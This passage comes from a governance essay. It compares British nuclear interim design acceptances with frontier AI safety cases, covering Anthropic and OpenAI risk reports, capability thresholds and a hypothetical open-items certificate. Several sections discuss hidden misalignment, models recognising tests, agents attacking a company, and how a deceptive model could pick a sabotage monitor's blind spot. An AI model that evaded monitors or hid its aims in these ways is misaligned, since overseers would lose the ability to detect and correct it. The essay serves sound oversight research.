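An inability argument fails when the model can do the task, and it weakens earlier, as scores approach the red line. Biology is a good example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives these results for the tests relevant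 to CB-1:

| Test | Result Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.22, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Evading the screening of DNA orders | All criteria met for 10 of 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |

These tests do not show that anyone could make a weapon, and Anthropic doubts that the last test is a good guide to whether the designs would work. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it had. Its argument then relies on safeguards, including automated filters (classifiers) that screen conversations. Anthropic adds that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed it. This is a sensible use of effort, but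 it could leave nobody sure how far past the threshold the model is.

For CB-2, Anthropic still argues that its model lacks the capability, but the evidence is mixed. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, and no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. Anthropic also lists weaknesses, such as a lack of new ideas and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

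In a less reassuring exercise, Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, gave five teams of biologists and language-model experts 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. Five teams is a very small sample, and the specialists noticed a technical conflict that the model had missed. But CB-2 concerns whether a model can substitute for rare expertise, and in this exercise it nearly did. Anthropic holds its judgement "with some uncertainty" and keeps extra biology safeguards in place, so safety depends less on that judgement being right.

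Tests have become even less useful for judging whether models could automate AI research. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in February 2026 that Anthropic could no longer rule out its higher risk level by testing and had relied on a survey of its own employees. In July he wrote in *Claude Opus 5* that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated", meaning models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic now asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress, and whether a model could substitute for its researchers. In August it said AI made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily check that estimate, though it may well be right.

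A model's lack of capability also supports some arguments that are mainly about something else. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 argues, as one of its main claims, that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks. That claim becomes harder to defend as models become more reliable.

### What became of the 2024 proposals

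*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much stricter scheme, based on how the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft. A regulator would have to authorise any very large training run before it started. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. The developer could release the model only after it met every requirement. The paper acknowledges serious difficulties in writing a complete list of requirements and in designing experiments reliable enough to show that a model meets them.

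Later work was mostly reporting by the companies themselves. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models are misaligned, meaning that they might act on aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic made such reports a regular part of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about frontier AI safety cases as "nascent".

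### How Anthropic reports its gaps

Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and a Risk Report on all its models together. The Risk Reports come out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic sets out planned safety work in separate Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The safety case for any one model is therefore spread over several documents. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

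The closest thing to a safety case is the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, describes this section as more formal than the sections on automated research and weapons. Anthropic's argument consists of eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (an inability argument). Another is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment that affects their behaviour in general. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

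Anthropic supports its "very unlikely" judgement with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of the training it used, and tests of the models' alignment. As with the UK EPR's computers, how strong these are together depends on how independent they are, because a model that can fool one check may also fool another. Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models probably came partly from similar tests, so at least two of the four may share a weakness.

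Anthropic names four limitations of its argument. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts might also be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. Recording these limitations is useful, but they are much harder to close than a GDA Issue because no agreed set of documents could settle whether a model sometimes recognises a test without showing it.

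Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, relied partly on the company's judgement that the earlier Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert capabilities than earlier models, which it took as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. It argued that the overall rating could stay at "low", but its inability claim was weaker than it had been in August.

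Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, keeps that rating. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and judges that it is far from able to replace the company's researchers. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to carry out tasks less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated, in tests without the usual additional safeguards.

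The card's best example of a conditional release concerns cybersecurity. Anthropic had found no critical jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards), but chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" while it worked on false alarms. The filters therefore block some harmless work. Most cybersecurity tasks go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), and Anthropic plans to give verified professionals broader access to the new model. In the card's summary, Anthropic states the problem, the restriction and the remedy, but not how long the wider margin will last.

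Withholding a model from the public does less to reduce the risk from misalignment. The August Risk Report claims that known or context-dependent misalignment is less likely to lead to catastrophe when customers use a model than when the company uses it internally. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, which appears to be stronger than its best released models, but using it internally still carries risk.

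### How OpenAI handled Astra

Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework. An inability argument can fail before anyone proves the model is dangerous, because the developer can no longer show that the model is below that level.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cited preliminary evidence about Astra and a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused some training of models meant for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, until it could "establish more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier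 AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

This was in effect a hold point on training, which can reduce risks inside the company that a restricted release cannot. But OpenAI both imposed and lifted the hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cybersecurity capabilities.

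OpenAI had dealt with another gap in July, in a model trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company stopped access to the model, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. OpenAI could not have listed these failures as open issues beforehand, because its existing tests had not found them.

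The table compares how the two developers handled these gaps.

| Known gap | Plan and date | Who decides when it is closed | What the developer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 may help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the safeguards in place; no end date | Anthropic | Some biology work, unless the user is verified |
| Opus 5.5's cybersecurity filters need a wide safety margin and block harmless work | Reduce false alarms and widen verified access; no date in the card's summary | Anthropic | Most cybersecurity tasks |
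| Anthropic's models may have hidden misalignment | Reassess with each release and Risk Report | Anthropic | No specific use, in the summary of the Opus 5.5 card |
| Astra reached the Critical level for cybersecurity | Strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment | OpenAI | First a large training run, until 28 August; after release, full cybersecurity capabilities for most users |
| OpenAI's long-task model failed in ways that tests had missed | New tests and monitoring, before limited access resumed | OpenAI | Internal access, now partly restored |

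The developers state these gaps quite openly, and in most cases they hold something back because of them. Their plans for closing the gaps rarely have a date, and in every row of the table the company that wants to use or sell the model also decides when the gap is closed.

### What outside reviewers found

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report in 2025 and later reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material available to the reviewers, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but METR's objection is the kind that often led ONR to raise a GDA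 Issue. METR had no power to make Anthropic resolve it.

Anthropic changed its rules on the governance and review of Risk Reports before the August edition. It also updated its thresholds for automated research and for new weapons, which makes the two editions harder to compare. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, could request an external review of the August report but had not. He was still moderately reassured by the report, because Anthropic had disclosed many problems it did not have to.

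The August report does include a review by Claude. A model can catch mistakes in a long document, but it cannot offer an independent opinion on whether models like itself are hiding something. Anthropic also has outside testers examine its models. METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). Such tests supply evidence for the safety case, but the testers do not necessarily judge whether the whole case is sound.

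Some critics worked only from the published documents. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance about the model goes further than its evidence, but does not claim the model is unsafe. Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for the model because it considered the model no more capable than an earlier one. The paper also notes that the model might have recognised the tests, and that very similar models graded its alignment.

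Reviewers can also miss a failure in how a company runs its safeguards. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed this in the August report. Its safety argument for CB-1 depends on these filters, so for eleven months the argument did not hold for part of the models' use. Someone would have had to check the running system against the safety case to find this gap early.

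### Can anyone outside the company stop a release?

OpenAI and Anthropic now tie their risk assessments to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), states that the company's assessment processes apply to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight. Anthropic has a similar compliance framework.

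Neither law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. The California law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It lets the state seek penalties if they don't, but it does not let the state block a release because a safety case is weak.

The European Commission has a stronger power under Article 93 of the EU AI Act. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. Under the Act's timetable, it could enforce these rules from August 2026. The Commission can therefore put conditions on a model in Europe. But a developer can release a model without waiting for the Commission's decision, whereas a company with a British nuclear site licence needs ONR's consent before it pours the concrete.

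## Could a frontier AI safety case be accepted with named open items?

Many authors have compared AI with nuclear technology, but there seems to be no published comparison with the interim DACs of 2011. The comparisons with them below and the worked example are therefore original. The existing literature contains arguments for and against treating a model like a reactor, and several schemes for approving models in stages.

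### What others have made of the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Many concern weapons, treaties and the politics of the 1940s. A newer group, which Hatz finds "quite optimistic", looks at how countries regulate the safety of reactors and other hazardous industries. These works argue that developers should prevent harm in advance, and several propose a single outside body to oversee them. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that AI changes faster than institutions can respond, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear rule would not work for AI.

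*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. It compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by misaligned AI, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. This is a large concession because a safety case has to explain what could go wrong and how likely it is.

In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to base decisions on such limits, so *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that companies rely mainly on thresholds for what a model can do. An AI regulator would probably have to write its open items in terms of capabilities too.

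*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) raises a deeper objection. Deep learning systems get their behaviour from training rather than from a design, so nobody can directly analyse them or audit them against regulations. The paper still favours an expert agency like those that oversee aviation and nuclear power, with licensing powers and the capacity to intervene quickly. A guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argues that a nuclear framework inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. But the commentary is about controlling nuclear weapons, which has little to do with how ONR assesses a cooling system.

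Some proposals come closer to generic design assessment. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes an approval scheme in which developers would make a safety case for a model's release before developing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a gate before release, where an unsatisfied regulator could require more tests, safeguards or training. The campaign group ControlAI wants developers to need a licence to train any model with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk. ControlAI's proposal is the closest to the interim acceptances of 2011, because the regulator would judge plans as well as results.

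There is also an argument against accepting any safety case with important gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for confidence that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. The UK EPR would have failed that standard in December 2011, since several of its 31 issues could have changed the conclusion. The interim DAC was defensible only because ONR kept a hold on construction.

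*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register related to a list of open items, in which the person who decides whether to use a system would record what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. They also devised tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

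### Would the conditions of 2011 hold for a model?

The 2011 arrangement depended on a frozen design reference, issues that ONR judged resolvable, credible plans to resolve them, an independent arbiter, and a hold point before the hazard existed.

A developer can freeze a model more exactly than EDF and AREVA could freeze a reactor. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files, and a digital fingerprint will show whether anyone has changed them. But the model's behaviour also depends on the software around it. According to *Lessons from External Review*, DeepMind's case did not make clear whether the assured "AI model" was only the language model or also included its tools, memory and safeguards. The case covered "internal deployment" in a company with about 185,000 employees but did not specify which teams would use the model. A proper design reference would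 list all of this, which would take some work but no new science.

ONR could often judge an issue resolvable because the problem was familiar. *Lessons Learnt from the UK Generic Design Assessment Process* (Jones, Moscrop and colleagues, 2017) lists faults that vendors of foreign designs often leave out of their analysis, including failures of support systems, accidents in the spent fuel pool and boron dilution. All three were among the EPR's issues. If an analysis revealed a problem, the designers could add a valve or remove a door. This suggests treating an issue as resolvable if people know what evidence would settle it and the developer has a remedy if that evidence is unfavourable.

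Some gaps in AI safety cases would pass this test, but others would not because, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

The plans are a smaller obstacle. Leading developers have the staff and computing power to run tests quickly, and unlike Westinghouse in 2011, they already have customers. A plan to run a known test by a set date, with the specialists already hired, can be credible, but a plan to continue research cannot be assessed in the same way because nobody knows when the research will succeed.

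Frontier AI today most clearly fails the condition of having an independent arbiter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" about a model's capabilities. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need the agreement of either.

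Hiring an outside reviewer would not be enough. Jones and colleagues, who worked at ONR, describe generic design assessment itself as technical advice, which the regulators give without exercising their legal powers. Vendors took the advice seriously because ONR would later decide whether anyone could build the reactor. METR can give Anthropic equally good advice, but it has no decision to make afterwards.

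### Where could the hold point go?

In December 2011 neither reactor had been built in Britain, so an unresolved issue could not hurt anyone there. But a trained model already exists, and its developer may be using it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that licensing only the release of models may be inadequate, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. *Certified Safe* lists secret internal use as one way a company could evade its scheme.

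A regulator could put the first hold point before training and assess the developer's security, monitoring and plans for containing the model, much as ONR assessed drawings. It could not yet test the model's capabilities, which the developer could only estimate. A reactor's main hazard begins at a known time, when the operator loads the fuel and starts the reaction, but a model may acquire a dangerous capability partway through training without anyone noticing. *Certified Safe* proposes estimating capabilities at checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training. This would narrow the uncertainty but could still miss a capability that nobody thought to test for.

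The best reply is that a developer can widen access in stages. A nuclear site licence has separate conditions for construction, design changes during construction, commissioning and changes to an existing plant, and ONR requires adequate safety documents under each. A model could need separate consents for training, isolated testing, use by staff, use by vetted customers and general release. Each stage adds people, tools or connections that could turn a gap in the safety case into an accident.

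Staged access works as a hold point for risks that come from those additions. If the gap is about whether the model could help someone build weapons, for example, withholding the model from the public removes most of the exposure. It does much less if the gap is about theft of the model, or about what the model might do to its own developer's systems. A regulator would have to require answers on those subjects before the earliest stage when the harm could happen, which might be training.

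### A hypothetical interim acceptance

Suppose a regulator can refuse each stage of access. On 1 March 2027 a developer submits a safety case for a model it has so far run only on isolated computers. It wants to deploy the model to its staff as a coding agent, and then to sell access to it. The safety case has three gaps, which the developer proposes as open items.

| | Untested capability domain | Unvalidated monitoring method | Case for an earlier checkpoint |
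|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | The case claims the model gives little help with causing disease in crops and livestock, but the developer tested it only on human disease. | The case claims a second AI model would catch this one if it secretly sabotaged code. Nobody has validated the monitor. | The tests and arguments describe checkpoint A. The developer has trained the model further and wants to use checkpoint B. |
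| Plan | Write tasks with specialists, run a controlled trial and report within 14 weeks. The regulator then has four weeks to review it. | Stage acts of sabotage, count how many the monitor catches, and continue research into hidden behaviour. | List every change since A, repeat on B the tests behind each claim, and revise the case within four weeks. The regulator then has two weeks. |
| Evidence for closure | Results below a limit set in advance, graded by outsiders; otherwise, evidence that safeguards block the help | A demonstration that the monitor catches sabotage the model is trying to hide | Results for B, the fingerprint of its weights, and a sample of tests repeated by the regulator |
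| Hold point | No outside customers | No use as a coding agent | B stays in isolated testing |
| Expiry date | 31 July 2027 | 30 September 2027 | 12 April 2027, or earlier if the weights change again |

The item about the earlier checkpoint is the easiest to accept. The developer already has the tests and only needs to repeat them, and if B does badly, the developer can go back to A. The regulator would mainly have to check that the developer listed every change. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues sets the allowance for further training at 10% of the computing power used in pre-training. This is easy to measure, but a short period of training on one kind of task could change the model's behaviour more than a long period on another.

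British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators have published joint principles for using AI in their industry. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) interprets them as calling for safety documents that evolve with the system. A safety case that still described one model checkpoint after the developer had moved to another would not meet that standard.

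The untested domain is also resolvable, but the plan needs more scrutiny. Suppose 10% of people can complete the trial's tasks without the model, and the developer wants to know whether the model raises this to 30%. It accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of people it needs in each group is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.1)² ≈ 59.

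The trial would therefore need nearly 120 people with suitable training, whereas the crop disease exercise that Anthropic reported had five teams. If the developer has not recruited anyone by 1 March, the regulator should doubt that it can finish in 14 weeks. If the trial goes badly, the developer can still treat the model as dangerous in this domain and rely on safeguards, as Anthropic does for known biological weapons, provided it can show that the safeguards work.

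### Why the monitoring item fails

The monitoring item fails the first part of the test because nobody can say what evidence would resolve it. The developer can stage acts of sabotage and count how many the monitor catches. By the formula used for the EPR's protection software, 300 catches in a row would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses no more than 1 in 100, but this assumes that the staged acts resemble real sabotage.

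This assumption is much weaker for a model that is trying not to be caught because, unlike a reactor pipe, the model can choose the failure that the safety systems handle worst. Suppose there are 100 kinds of sabotage, and the monitor always catches 99 of them and always misses the other. A model that chose among them at random would escape detection once in 100 attempts on average, but a model that had worked out the monitor's weakness would escape every time. Tests drawn at random from the 100 kinds would measure the same 1% miss rate in both cases.

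The developer cannot solve this by collecting genuine examples. It does not know whether the model has hidden aims, and a model that had them might recognise a staged test and behave well. The proposed expiry date is therefore a guess about when a research problem will be solved. Under HSE's 2010 guidance, such an item would have ruled out even an interim DAC.

The developer could still rescue its application by claiming less. It could replace the item with a narrower one, whether the monitor catches 99% of attempts at the kinds of sabotage on a stated list, and the regulator could test this by the end of May. The safety case would then have to rely on some other protection against hidden sabotage, such as denying the model access to the internet and to the code that customers use.

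Human approval of each change would help, but the developer should not rely on it alone. *Lessons from External Review* cites the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, as evidence that one accepted change can cause severe harm without unusual skill at deception. In their fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues also considered the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and code already in products. The evidence for closing the narrower item should therefore show how quickly staff can stop the model and undo its work.

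Some doubts would not belong on the list of open items. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes "contextual doubt", which comes from conditions outside the developer's control, and suggests monitoring as one way to manage doubts about what happens after release. For example, nobody can fully settle before release how millions of customers will use a model. ONR would probably have made that question an Assessment Finding, with a deadline at a later stage.

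### Can pilot studies make up for missing engineering?

Most of the reactor issues drew on established engineering, such as stress calculations, flood barriers and electrical supplies. Much less exists for AI, even where it does a narrow job in a nuclear plant. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* quotes the regulators as finding "limited established relevant good practice" for regulating AI. Two of the difficulties, according to a study hosted by ONR, are that engineers cannot trace a system's behaviour to its designers' intentions and that testing may miss unusual cases. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) expects traditional safety cases to struggle with the certainty that nuclear uses require.

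This weakens the comparison with 2011, because ONR judged that many issues could be resolved by reference to good practice. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, nevertheless outlined a safety case for a hypothetical robot that uses AI on a nuclear site. They thought this was possible partly because the robot's surroundings are well constrained. A coding agent that can reach only one company's test systems is similarly constrained, unlike a general-purpose model sold to the public.

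The pilot studies that settled the dispute over the EPR's software are the best precedent for dealing with an immature method. ONR has since done something similar with AI. In 2023 it ran a pilot with the Environment Agency in which regulators and industry worked out together how to assure new uses of AI before wider deployment. In May 2026 ONR (2026) published the results of a second, seven-month project on computer vision and data classification.

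An AI regulator could do the same for the monitor in the example. Developers could try it on a few known kinds of sabotage, and the regulator could then decide what claim the method might support. But the EPR pilots showed only that the checking methods were feasible, which was acceptable in the safety case because the design also had a backup without software. Without such a backup, a pilot study would not justify accepting a developer's original claim about its monitor.

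### Open items on a model that is about to be replaced

ONR closed the first of the EPR's issues fifteen weeks after the interim DAC. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are sixty days apart. In the example above, the developer might have a new model ready before it finishes the trial on crop and livestock disease. It could then drop the old model and its open items, and submit the new one with the same gap and a fresh deadline.

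A regulator could prevent this by attaching each item to the claim instead of the model. The item and its original expiry date would then carry over to the new model unless the developer had new evidence that settled the item. The developer could reuse some of the work, including the trial's tasks and trained graders, but not the results, because a more capable model might give more help.

The regulator would face pressure to treat small updates as harmless. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for applications of a licensed model that do not significantly upgrade its capabilities. This would save the regulator much work, but someone would have to decide which upgrades were significant. ONR had the same difficulty with the AP1000 changes that Westinghouse classified as minor, but those were engineering changes with written descriptions, whereas an AI developer may not know beforehand what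 further training will do.

Inability arguments have a particular weakness here, because the developer is working to increase some of the capabilities whose absence makes the model safe. *Lessons from External Review* notes, for example, that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful. The reviewers want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An open item could include the same kind of trigger, so that the acceptance would lapse as soon as the model showed that behaviour, even before the expiry date.

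Closing old items can still be worthwhile even though models are replaced quickly, because developers keep older models in service, as Anthropic does with Opus 4.8. But a company would have little commercial reason to spend months closing items on a model it was about to retire. If it could not close an item within the model's likely life, the honest course would be to withhold the affected use permanently.

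### A named gap and an apparent approval

Naming a gap is better than leaving it hidden because other people can then check it. DeepMind published its safety case, and six outsiders working about one day a week for three months found concerns that affected its scope. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. A certificate with open items would remove that doubt because each item would be tied to a pending decision.

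Publishing every detail of an open item could help malicious users. If the regulator disclosed that nobody had tested a model on livestock disease, for example, they would know where to try. The regulator could instead publish each item's general subject, hold point and date, and show the full text only to vetted reviewers. This would make outside checking harder, so the regulator should have to justify each omission.

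The greater danger is that people would mistake the certificate for approval. This happened to some extent in 2011, when headlines reported that both reactors had passed. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues already argue that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because adequate ones are so hard to write or review. A misleading headline could not put a reactor into operation, but it could lead a customer with early access to a model to start using it the same day. Using the word "acceptance" in the certificate's title would be a mistake. "Not cleared for general release", followed by the number of open items, would be harder to misquote.

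Interim acceptance could also become permanent. Once vetted customers build products on a restricted model, withdrawing it would harm them as well as the developer. The developer would already be earning money from the current stage, so it would have less reason to close an item that blocked only the next stage. The 2011 certificates had no protection against this kind of delay, and the AP1000's certificate stayed valid throughout Westinghouse's long pause.

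For a model, the default should be the reverse. If an item is still open on its expiry date, the consents that relied on it should lapse, and the model should return to the previous stage of access. If the item is keeping the model at its first stage, the application should fail. The regulator should grant an extension only if there is new evidence that the plan is still credible. It would face strong objections the first time it enforced this rule, but if it extended the deadline just to avoid disruption, developers would have little reason to take the next one seriously.
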